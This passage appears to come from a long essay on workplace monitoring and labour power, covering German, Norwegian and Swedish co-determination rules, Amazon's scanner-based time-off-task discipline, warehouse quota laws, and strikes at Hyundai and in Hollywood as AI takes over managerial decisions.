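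In 1975, the Federal Labour Court decided that a device counted as "designed" to monitor people if it could do so, whatever the employer intended. Otherwise, employers might have made the right useless by saying that a computer was for accounts. The decision extended the right to much of the computing equipment that firms bought over the next fifteen years. According to Eurofound's *Reform of Works Constitution Act proposed* (2001), the law itself stayed almost the same for nearly three decades after 1972.

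The right had limits. In a 1986 ruling reprinted by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2010), Germany's computing society, the court allowed an employer to store details such as a worker's sex, marital status, schooling and languages, because they were not information about conduct or performance. A council also had to find out about a system before it could object. In a case published by the legal publisher Haufe, a council learned in early 1982 that a firm in its group had bought a personnel information system for all the subsidiaries. The council repeatedly asked in writing what data the employer held, and the dispute was still in the courts in 1987. Later judges also limited what a council could agree to. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) treated an agreement that allowed permanent recording of individual work steps as a serious intrusion on employees'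 personal rights.

These cases come from councils determined enough to go to court, so they are poor evidence of what happened in an ordinary factory. Workers who had not elected a council had no say under section 87. Where there was a council, the usual result was probably an agreement about which data the employer could collect and who could see them, rather than a ban on monitoring.

### Norway's data stewards

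In the early 1970s Norway's metalworkers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Local union members studied the planning and production systems their employers were installing, and wrote down what they wanted from the systems. In 1975 the union federation LO and the main employers' federation signed a national agreement on computer systems.

Employers had to tell shop stewards about planned systems early and in ordinary language. Workers could elect a steward for computing, usually called a data steward. *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, a newspaper report of Nygaard's 1980 talk in New Zealand, lists the main rights in such agreements as information, retraining and a part in developing the systems. The data steward could not refuse a system. If local talks failed, either side could take the dispute to the national federations, but management kept the final decision.

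Norwegian unions and employers handled computers much as they had handled time study. The basic agreement of LO and NHO (1978), as the two federations are now called, provides for stewards elected under its rules on time studies and under the data agreement. By the next version, LO and NHO (1982), the data agreement also covered technological development in general. LO's agreement with another employers' federation, LO and Virke (2022), still includes guidelines on time and work studies alongside a framework agreement on computer systems.

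The most encouraging evidence of what this achieved comes from Noble, who compared American aerospace firms with the Kongsberg weapons factory in Norway. Machinists at Kongsberg routinely edited the programs for their numerically controlled machines. Noble partly credited laws requiring employers to involve workers when introducing new technology. But Kongsberg also had a strong and well-informed union, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement added. A steward with the same rights but no allies in the computer department might have received many documents and still changed nothing.

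### Sweden's duty to negotiate first

Swedish unions had long accepted the employer's right to manage, and the Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976) was an attempt to limit it. An employer with a union contract must open negotiations before deciding on any significant change to the business or to working conditions, without waiting for the union to ask. This covers a decision to buy machines if they would change people's work significantly, so it goes further than the American duty to bargain over effects. If local talks fail, the union can insist on talks at national level. After that, as the Swedish National Mediation Office explains, the employer decides. Saco's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act*, a guide from a Swedish union federation, tells members that the duty to negotiate does not give them a veto, but does give them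 a chance to investigate and state their views first.

The act gives unions a veto only over contracting out. A union can forbid it if the plan would break the law, the collective agreement or accepted practice in the industry. Fibreboard's maintenance workers had won only a right to negotiate over the same kind of decision. But the Swedish union must have proper grounds, and the loss of members' jobs alone isn't enough.

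Workers gained a more unusual advantage in disputes over what their contract required them to do, because the union's view applies until a court rules. If a manager tells a lathe operator to run a second lathe and the union says his contract doesn't require it, he can refuse. An employer with extraordinary reasons can insist on the work unless it is dangerous, but must then start talks at once and go to court if they fail. A union that makes such a claim without any grounds has to pay damages.

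The act also encouraged unions to negotiate separate agreements on the management of work, which could let workers' representatives make some decisions alone. If an employer refused to include such terms in a pay agreement, the union could later strike for them. The main private employers did not sign a general agreement with the unions until 1982. It promised employees a part in planning new technology, but managers usually kept the final decision.

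## Software that assigns, times and judges work, 1990 to 2026

Norwegian and Swedish unions could bargain over computers in the 1980s, but most American office workers had no union. In 1987 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that employers judged 4 to 6 million office workers at least partly by statistics from their computers. A supervisor could see how many transactions a clerk handled, how long each one took, and when she stopped for a break. In Norway, Sweden and West Germany, employers generally used these statistics to measure groups of workers instead of individuals.

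Congress considered limits on electronic monitoring for several years without passing any. *Is Electronic Monitoring Getting the Plug Pulled?* (Anderson, 1993) dates the first bill to 1987. The bills were mild, and Senator Paul Simon opened a Senate hearing on one of them by stressing that it would restrict monitoring without outlawing it. ProPublica's *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act* lists 161 cosponsors for the 1993 House version, only nine of them Republicans, and no major action after August 1994. In a 1995 *Wired* article excerpted by Elon University, John Whalen blamed the lack of progress on gridlock over health-care reform and, to a lesser extent, lobbying by manufacturers. The Watertown moulders' allies had avoided this kind of problem in 1915 by attaching their ban to acts that Congress had to pass.

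### From the first scan to dismissal

The handheld barcode scanner let employers time manual work as closely as office work. Amazon, the second-largest private employer in the United States, has the best-documented system. The main sources are leaked papers and *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Nearly 500 workers told the committee about their jobs. These workers chose to come forward, so their experience may be worse than average, but some of the strongest evidence comes from Amazon's own documents.

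A worker who picks an item off a shelf scans its barcode before putting it in a bin. The scan tracks the item and records who handled it and when. From these records the software calculates the worker's rate, in items per hour, and the seconds between scans. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee of expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods away, 450 for picking them and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a worker seals a package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

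Near St Louis, managers gave one packer a card that listed a time in seconds for every part of her job, much like the instruction cards at Taylor's plants. She had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty. Her hourly target was 80 boxes, or one every 45 seconds, so the extra eight seconds may have been an allowance for delays.

The software also counts the time when nobody is scanning. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), written for the JFK8 warehouse in New York, explain how managers should deal with "time off task". They set the tool to add up every gap of five minutes or more and looked for the worker with the highest total. A manager then asked that worker for an explanation and could subtract time lost to real obstacles, such as a fault in the tracking. What was left determined the penalty:

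| Unexplained time off task | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes, for the first time in 12 months | First written warning |
| 60–119 minutes in one day, or 30–59 minutes while on a first warning | Final written warning |
| 2 hours in one day, or 30 minutes while on a final warning | Dismissal |

A worker could therefore lose their job over three unexplained half-hours in a year. A human resources officer had to approve each warning. Permanent staff with 90 days' service could appeal some penalties to the site leader or a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but temporary agency staff could not.

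Amazon has since softened these rules. In June 2021, according to Insurance Journal, it began averaging time off task over a longer period. It later told the Senate committee that it counts time off task only once a worker has more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift. But managers could still punish shorter gaps as "idle time". In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 idle minutes and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

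In a separate process for slow work, Amazon compares people doing the same job in the same building each week and may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. The rule applies only after 160 hours on the job, and in 2020 it also applied only to workers whose rate was less than half the expected rate. The committee could not find out whether that second condition still applied. Without it, one picker could avoid discipline by speeding up, but if a hundred pickers all sped up by a tenth, five of them would still be in the slowest 5% and could be disciplined.

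### How an app hands out rides

A ride-hailing platform has no workplace to monitor and no shifts to enforce, so it steers people with prices and information. Chicago Booth's *How Does Work Change When Your Supervisor Is an App?*, written around 2019, describes how Uber did this with its drivers. The app offered a driver a ride without identifying the passenger, and it showed the destination only when the driver arrived at the pickup. This kept drivers from turning down passengers because of their race or neighbourhood, a long-standing complaint about taxis, and from turning down rides that paid badly. Passengers rated the driver, and a driver with low ratings could lose access to work.

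Uber set the terms of payment and offered bonuses for driving in certain places, at certain times, or for a certain number of trips. Suppose a driver gets an extra $60 for completing 40 trips in a weekend. The 40th trip then pays its ordinary fare plus $60, so a tired driver who has completed 39 has a strong reason to keep driving. Taylor's differential piece rate gave a worker who had finished nine forgings much the same reason to finish a tenth.

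Uber could also test different terms on different drivers. Alex Rosenblat, who wrote a book about the company, gave the example of a feature that let drivers ask for rides in a chosen direction, usually home. Uber introduced a 30% pay cut for those rides and later suspended it. A company spokesperson said the money was meant for other drivers in the area. Drivers could complain about such a change only after it had reached them, and two drivers in the same place might be working under different terms without knowing it.

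Unlike a warehouse picker, a driver can switch the app off at any time. This gives much more freedom to someone earning a little extra than to a driver who relies on the app to pay the rent.

### What differs from the stopwatch

Dwight Merrick had to stand next to a moulder to time him, and the moulder could work slowly until Merrick left. A warehouse scanner times every item on every shift, so a worker who wanted to distort the times would have to work slowly all year and risk a warning. The timing also costs the employer almost nothing extra, because the warehouse already needs the scans to track its stock.

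Standards can also change more easily. A time study took days or weeks, and employers who had paid for one had some reason to keep the standard it produced. Amazon's expected rates vary with the building, the season, the number of packages and the number of people at work, so even one job in one warehouse has no fixed rate. Some workers see their rate on a screen all day, while others learn that they have fallen behind only when a manager tells them, sometimes weeks later.

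By then it is hard to remember why the scanner was idle for twelve minutes on a Tuesday. Workers told the Senate committee that they kept notebooks or used timers on their watches to defend themselves, just as the Watertown moulders had secretly measured Hendry's work themselves. But a worker's notebook covers only their own time, so it can't show whether the ranking is right, which also depends on everyone else's records.

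The first-line managers who enforce these standards often have little say over them. At several Amazon warehouses they must check on the slowest workers every shift, using software that supplies the questions. One question was whether the worker took less than a second to read the display and identify the number of items. Upper managers track whether the checks are done. One first-line manager disliked the checks because a slow worker might simply be having a bad day. Foremen had complained of losing their authority to Taylor's planning departments, but they could at least go and argue with the planners.

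Continuous records have one advantage for workers. In 1987, some employees told the Office of Technology Assessment that computer statistics were a fairer basis for judging them than a supervisor's opinion, and an exact log can disprove a manager's false accusation of idling. But a log can't show how much rest a person needs. Taylor had to judge that himself, and so did the manager in DuPont who excused the walk to the toilet but not the time spent there.

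### How common it is

The best figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It asked whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives these results:

| | At least one tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
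|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures make algorithmic management look more advanced than it often is. The definition includes programs that only draw up a rota or record working hours, and the software needn't use AI. A firm counts even if it uses a tool for only some of its staff. But American firms seldom use only such simple tools. More than three-quarters of their managers reported at least ten of the 15 kinds.

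Firms are more cautious about using software to punish workers. Across the six countries, 23% used it to reward good performance and 14% used it to punish poor performance. Firms with no such tools gave cost as the main reason in every country. Staff resistance came second except in the United States, where the second reason was a lack of skills. That fits the weakness of American unions, although the survey can't show that unions caused the difference.

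Managers mostly liked the tools, and 60% thought their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds of those using them reported at least one problem. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was that it was unclear who was responsible for a wrong decision. 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, though they would have to explain it to their staff. Workers may know even less. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that one in three of the roughly 1,400 European workers surveyed were uninformed about the tools. The union federation helped to run the survey.

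### What software decides without a manager

Firms have handed the choice of a worker's next task to software more completely than any other managerial decision. Software chooses which shelf an Amazon picker goes to next and which driver gets a ride, and a supervisor could not make these choices fast enough.

Software also turns down many job applicants. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities and a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%, which seems to mean that about one applicant in ten was rejected by every employer they applied to. The vendor's own audits had shown no bias because they used only combined figures. A manager may still choose among the remaining candidates, but has no occasion to reconsider those the software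 rejected.

It is harder to tell who decides on discipline. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Amazon's system could warn and dismiss workers without a supervisor's involvement, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal papers on how the system "automatically" identified people for termination. Yet the JFK8 guidelines required a conversation and a human resources officer's approval before any warning for time off task. These accounts are compatible if the software picks out the worker and proposes the penalty, and a person then approves it. How much of a check this approval provides depends on how often managers refuse, which Amazon has not published.

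AI agents that run a whole business remain rare, and much of what people know about them comes from the companies that sell or promote them. Even at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, people made the final decision to dismiss the employee. Widely used software mostly does narrower jobs, such as ranking, filtering and scheduling, while a manager remains formally in charge.

### Injuries, effort and pay

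In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded 31% more injuries per hour worked than the average American warehouse. Amazon is so large that it raises this average, and its rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023. The company prefers to compare itself only with large warehouses, which makes it look better. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of timing workers, because Amazon's buildings and machinery also differ from its competitors', and many competitors presumably monitor their workers too.

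Better evidence comes from the pandemic. In March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, paused discipline for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. Injury rates fell 40% below their 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria investigated why, testing 42 possible causes, such as staffing, the weight people lifted and disciplinary warnings, against 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. It concluded that pausing discipline had helped reduce injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. An additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury.

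The pandemic changed many things at once, and 42 variables may not capture them all. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury, so the warning may not have caused it. Someone who can take a day off for a sore shoulder may never report it as an injury. Still, Amazon's own analysts thought the link was strong enough to recommend keeping the pause and offering more time off. Senior managers rejected both ideas and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity.

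The analysts then calculated that pickers could work 21% faster, going from 282 items an hour to 341, without more injuries. But this would have required full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid time off, among other changes, and the committee saw no sign that Amazon made them. A second study, Project Elderwand, identified how many repetitions pickers could do before they risked hurting their backs, and found that they regularly did more. Amazon declined to limit them to that number.

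Amazon resumed disciplining warehouse workers for slow work in October 2020, at first the slowest 3% and later the slowest 5%. While this discipline was paused, managers had written workers up more often for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pause had led them to rely more on these other forms of control, so banning a single measurement may not limit managers' control overall.

The evidence on effort is weaker. Many Amazon workstations have games that progress faster when the worker works faster. According to an internal checklist for managers, workers who used them became 20% more productive over time than those who didn't, but this may be because keen workers are more likely to play. Some warehouses also ran contests with prizes such as vending-machine coins or extra unpaid time off, although company policy forbade rewards for working faster.

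Workers told the committee that a higher rate brought no bonus and no better chance of promotion. Taylor's pieceworkers at least earned something for their extra output. California Legislature's *CA AB701*, a 2021 law on warehouse quotas, points out that a higher quota can also cancel out a raise. Suppose the minimum wage rises from $15 an hour to $16.50, and the employer raises the quota from 300 items an hour to 330. The labour cost of each item stays at 5 cents, so the raise only matches the extra work. The spinner in Columbia, South Carolina, had complained of much the same thing in 1933.

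None of this measures how many people quit because of the software. According to the AI Incident Database, Amazon said less than 1% of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or failing to meet the required rate. That figure leaves out everyone who resigned after a warning or when they expected one.

### Fewer union members

These workers are much less likely to have a union than the car workers of 1950 were. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts membership at 10.0% of American wage and salary workers in 2025, down from 20.1% in 1983. Membership was 5.9% in the private sector and 32.9% in government. The 2025 figures leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

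Most of the fall in the union membership rate since 1983 came from growth in jobs that never had a union. The number of members dropped from 17.7 million to 14.7 million, but even if it had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to about 12%. Some industries that employ many Americans have hardly any union members, such as finance (0.8%) and restaurants and bars (1.8%). Being service industries can't fully explain this, because nearly a third of workers in education belong to a union. Private employers have more reason than a school district to fight a union, since higher labour costs can lose them customers. The law has also helped them resist, for example by letting them permanently replace workers who strike over pay.

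A scattered workforce also makes organising harder. For *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026), Reiber, Chator and colleagues interviewed 17 American workers about using chat apps to build unions. They argue that people now lack the shared spaces that helped unions grow in the 1930s, and cite research suggesting that surveillance and algorithmic management make matters worse. Software is unlikely to have been the main cause of the unions' decline, because membership had already fallen from about 35% in 1954 to 20% by 1983, before employers could time most manual work by computer.

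The decline may have paused. EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025* reports that unions represented 16.5 million workers that year, including some who weren't members. This was 463,000 more than in 2024 and the most in 16 years. The share of all workers represented by unions rose from 11.1% to 11.2%.

### Warehouse quota laws

Few warehouse workers can bargain over pace, so some states have regulated it directly. California's law, AB 701, took effect on 1 January 2022. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, the law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, and agency staff may count towards these totals.

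California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, requires an employer to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and of what may happen if they miss it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *New California Law Imposes Strict Limits on Warehouse Distribution Centers*. The employer may not set a quota that keeps workers from taking meal and rest breaks or following safety rules. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *AB 701 Legislative Report* adds that a quota may be unlawful if it leaves no time to go to the toilet.

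Workers can also ask for their own quota and work records. According to the law firm Ogletree, if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. A warehouse with an injury rate at least one and a half times the industry average must be reported to the labour commissioner. Workers can sue to make an employer comply, but the employer gets a chance to correct violations before it can be sued for penalties.

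AB 701 is much milder than the ban that protected the arsenal workers. A scanner that records every second is surely a "time-measuring device", so the 1915 rider would have stopped a supervisor from using one to time a government employee. California lets employers time any worker and set a demanding pace, provided they disclose the pace and leave room for breaks and safety. But AB 701 covers private companies, which the rider never did.

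New York passed its own law in 2022, and Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. Much of the argument since then has been over what counts as a quota. Amazon says it has no "fixed quotas". It ranks workers, and a rule that singles out the slowest 5% has no number to print on a notice, because nobody knows the cut-off until the week is over. California nevertheless fined the company nearly $6 million over its quotas in June 2024, an amount equal to about an hour and a half of its 2023 profits. Amazon contested the fine. It is still unclear whether the laws have reduced injuries, and the Senate committee's national figures can't settle the question because they combine states with and without a quota law.

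France tried to limit the data instead of the quota. In December 2023 its data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring*, the authority objected to three automatic alerts. One recorded ten minutes or more without a scan, and another covered shorter gaps. The third, called the "stow machine gun", flagged anyone who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart, which Amazon treated as a sign of careless work. Through this alert, a supervisor could see details such as a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

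PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that France's highest administrative court ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three alerts were lawful. The court accepted that the machine-gun alert was for catching mistakes and didn't force anyone to work faster. It still upheld €15 million of the original €32 million fine, mainly because Amazon had kept every worker's figures for 31 days without showing why it needed them so long. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon, while defending its system, had already responded to the original fine by promising to switch off the machine-gun alert and to wait 30 minutes instead of ten before flagging an idle scanner.

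## Whether strikes, quitting and workers' knowledge survive the transfer of decisions to AI

Amazon's scanners can time every item a picker handles, but Amazon still needs the picker. Workers have relied on their employers' need for them when they kept knowledge from managers, quit or went on strike. Owners have also needed managers to run each new system, and some managers were slow to cooperate. How much AI reduces these needs depends on how much it takes over. It may only direct people who still do the work. In a partial transfer, it also does some of the work and makes some managerial decisions, and in a near-full transfer it does most of both.

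### Withheld knowledge

The machinists at Midvale could hold back their output because Taylor didn't know how long a job should take and few of them broke ranks. Craftsmen also knew how to make the product, which their employers often did not.

When software only directs workers, the employer learns how long each task takes. A scanner logs the times on every shift, so workers can't agree to keep them secret. Workers keep more of their knowledge of how to do the job. For example, a courier may know that an entrance closes at six when the app doesn't show it. That helps her finish her round, but couriers could hardly force a company to change its terms by withholding what they know about entrances.

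In a partial transfer, the employer needs the workers' knowledge only until the AI system has learned it. Suppose an insurer wants software that spots false invoices and asks its 100 claims handlers to let it record how they spot them. If 95 refuse and five agree, the insurer may still get most of what it needs. At Midvale, five men who worked faster would have shown Taylor what was possible, but they couldn't have done the other men's work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

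People who work alongside AI also learn where it goes wrong. If claims handlers quietly correct the AI's decision on one claim in twenty, they could stop and let the mistakes reach customers. Managers might take weeks to work out why complaints had risen. The handlers would have some leverage while the AI kept making these mistakes, but every correction they had already made would help the developers fix it.

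Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose bargaining over knowledge on a much larger scale. They want journalists, researchers and artists to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies over the use of their work and payment for it. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A single reporter therefore has little bargaining power, but a large enough group could withhold its work. The group would also have to stop companies from getting the same material indirectly. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such bargaining doesn't break antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing on prices.

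Screenwriters tried something similar in 2026, when the Writers Guild of America (WGA) sought payment for scripts that studios license for training AI. The resulting contract, according to the WGA's summary, requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial system that generates material. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment. The studios did not agree to pay, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so the writers couldn't withhold those scripts and could only threaten to stop writing new ones.

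Once nearly all decisions have passed to AI, withholding knowledge works only if AI still needs something that people produce. Vincent and colleagues expect AI systems to need a steady supply of new human work. If so, reporters could keep some leverage even over companies that employ almost nobody, but they will lose it if AI can gather news and do research by itself. A warehouse picker probably has little to withhold in either case.

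### Quitting

Quitting hurt Ford before the five-dollar day because the company needed thousands of people every morning and Detroit had other jobs for them.

An employer that uses software only to direct workers still has to replace those who leave, but the software can make replacing them cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who solved 15% more problems per hour on average with AI assistance. The less experienced agents improved most. If a recruit with the software can soon do nearly as well as a veteran, the veteran's resignation costs the firm less. Staff turnover also fell, so the software doesn't seem to have made agents want to leave.

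In a partial transfer, a resignation may suit the employer. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, a fifth of them leave each year, and AI lets it leave their posts empty. After three years it has 512 staff, without dismissing anyone or paying severance. Anyone who quit in protest helped the firm make the change. The same article cites research on industrial robots in Germany, where much of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing rather than from dismissals, so those young people had no manufacturing job to quit.

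Quitting also depends on having somewhere else to work. If only one insurer brings in claims software, a claims handler can avoid it by moving to a rival, but once most insurers have it, she may have to leave the industry, much as car workers who wanted to escape the assembly line had to by the late 1920s.

Some people refuse to work for companies they consider harmful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this will have less effect when such companies can easily hire competent AI workers. If companies transferred nearly all decisions to AI, few staff would be left to resign. The engineers who keep the systems running might still cause serious trouble by leaving, until AI could do their jobs too.

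### What a strike costs the employer

A strike works if the employer loses more by holding out than by settling, and if the strikers can last long enough for that to happen. As a rough model, suppose the daily cost to the firm is its daily margin, meaning what it normally earns from a day's output after the costs of producing it, multiplied by the share of output it loses. For a firm with a daily margin of $1 million:

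| Share of output that continues | Cost of the strike per day | Days until the strike has cost $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800,000 | 10 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 16 |
| 90% | $100,000 | 80 |

If software lets the firm keep 90% of its output going during a strike instead of 20%, the firm's daily loss falls from 80% of the margin to 10%. The strikers then have to stay out eight times as long to do the same damage, and they lose their full wages every day. Many families that could manage ten days without pay could not manage eighty.

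A few workers can stop production even when machines do most of the work. If robots run 40 of the 45 stations on an assembly line and people run the other five, those five people can stop the whole line. At Flint, a few hundred men in the right plants stopped most of General Motors. A partial transfer could therefore increase the power of the workers who remain, at least for a time. But an employer can train supervisors to fill five posts, or pay five people very well to stay at work. The five workers might reasonably take the money, and the people who used to work at the other 40 stations would gain nothing.

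When software directs workers without replacing them, a strike can cost the employer as much as ever but may be harder to organise. Couriers who work for the same app may never meet, and the company can use the app to offer a bonus to anyone who works through the strike. In Denmark, a 2024 agreement between the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F is meant to help with workers' isolation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes how the platform links to an online "digital clubhouse" where cleaners can talk and elect representatives without the employer watching. The agreement also makes the company responsible for its algorithm's decisions and lets cleaners challenge them.

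If nearly all decisions were transferred to AI, a strike by the remaining staff would do the employer little harm unless the strikers did work that the software couldn't do. Even then, the employer would have a strong reason to automate that work next.

### Hyundai and the dockworkers

Hyundai Motor's South Korean workers went on strike partly over humanoid robots that the company did not plan to use in production until 2028. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, and intends to use humanoids first at its plant in the US state of Georgia and then more widely. Lee (2026) reported in June, in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, that the union was ready to threaten a strike to protect jobs from the robots. The union also wanted higher bonuses and a later retirement age. It began partial strikes in July and held its first full-day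 strike in ten years on 21 August.

Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in all, which disrupted 120 hours of production across two shifts. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives Hyundai's own estimate of more than 1 trillion won. Lost sales overstate the cost, because the company saved on parts and can build some of the cars later. If robots had kept 90% of production going during strikes that would otherwise have stopped all of it, Hyundai would have lost about 5,500 vehicles over the same 60 hours.

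The workers used this leverage mainly to get money. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) lists a 4.1% rise in base pay, a bonus of four months' base pay and further payments. On AI, the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, and Hyundai promised to share information about new projects. The company will hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, equal to about 1.3% of the union's membership. After members accepted the deal, the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reported that Hyundai had also dropped ten legal actions against the union for damages or asset seizure.

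*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes an analysis of the deal as a trade between the pace of change in the factories and job security. The 500 posts offer some security, but nothing in the reported terms lets the union refuse a robot. Either the members cared more about pay, or Hyundai would not give up authority over its factories under any pressure the union could apply. General Motors took much the same position on an outside umpire in 1940.

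American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts secured more authority over automation than Hyundai's union did. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them went on strike for three days, closing ports from Maine to Texas. The contract they ratified in February 2025 raised wages by 62% over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may still introduce semi-automated equipment, but the contract includes job protections when they do. The dockworkers already had contract limits on automation, whereas Hyundai's union was asking for new ones. They could also hold up much of the country's trade, so the government and thousands of importers wanted a quick settlement.

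### The Hollywood agreements

American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. The writers' agreement provides that AI-generated text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require it. The studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. The actors' agreement generally requires a studio to get a performer's informed consent, and to pay them, to create and use their digital replica. The studio must also give the union notice and a chance to bargain before it uses a synthetic performer, one that AI generates without copying a particular person. AI was only one of the issues, and SAG-AFTRA valued its gains in pay and benefits at more than $1 billion.

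Studios had strong reasons to settle the 2023 strikes, because they had no software that could write and act a film that audiences would pay to see. The strikes show that workers can win rules on AI while employers still need them, but we can't tell from them what the same unions would win from a studio that had a good substitute for their members.

In 2026 both unions settled without a strike. The writers reached a deal within weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and the WGA (2026) reported that 90% of those voting approved the contract. It kept the 2023 protections and added the notice about training licences. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI. The writers had concentrated on their health fund, which was short of money because jobs had declined and medical costs had soared. Their modest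 gains on AI may therefore be due more to a shrinking industry and different priorities than to any loss of leverage to software.

The actors got a more unusual protection. Producers may not use a digital replica to replace a performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. This clause protects the strike by stopping employers from using one kind of AI to reduce what it costs them. Its value depends on whether it still binds the studios after the contract expires, when actors would normally strike. It also seems to cover only replicas. The producers stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, which leaves them wide discretion.

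Members approved the actors' deal by a similar margin, but only about 19% voted, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the studios proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable, and that the union accepted once the studios had made it worthwhile. The unions may regret the longer term, because AI may be able to do much more of their members' work by 2030, when they next negotiate full contracts.

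Most workers have no agreement on AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a 2025 study by the EU agency Eurofound in which 20% of European service unions reported a collective agreement on AI. It also gives a figure of 42% for unions in talks on the subject, though the two groups may overlap. These are shares of unions rather than workers, and agreements may range from a promise of training to a limit on dismissals. In the United States, more than three dozen newsroom contracts had AI clauses by May 2025, but they often don't cover freelancers.

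### Managers who won't cooperate

Soviet factory directors obstructed time study in the 1920s even though the state backed it, and some British managers worked to discredit the Bedaux engineers' figures. Both groups could do this because they knew their factories better than their superiors did, and their superiors needed them to run the factories.

Software that directs workers can also record what their managers do, as it does at Amazon. A first-line manager there can still accept a worker's explanation but can't skip the required checks unnoticed.

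In a partial transfer, a manager may have to approve an AI system's recommendations and can refuse them, as the people at Andon Labs could have refused to dismiss the shop worker. But a manager who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for close oversight to succeed. Managers have a reason to insist on close oversight, because they may take the blame for a bad decision, but one who spends an hour on each case will soon have to explain the delay.

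By the time nearly all decisions are being transferred to AI, most middle managers will be gone, and only directors and owners will be able to object. Their objection would count for more than a foreman's ever did, because the head of a firm can refuse to let software choose its investments and suppliers. Competition discourages this, since investors can move their money to firms that delegate more and grow faster. A monopoly or a family firm with loyal customers could hold out for longer, as could a public body, which has no rival to undercut it.

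### Change without a visible trigger

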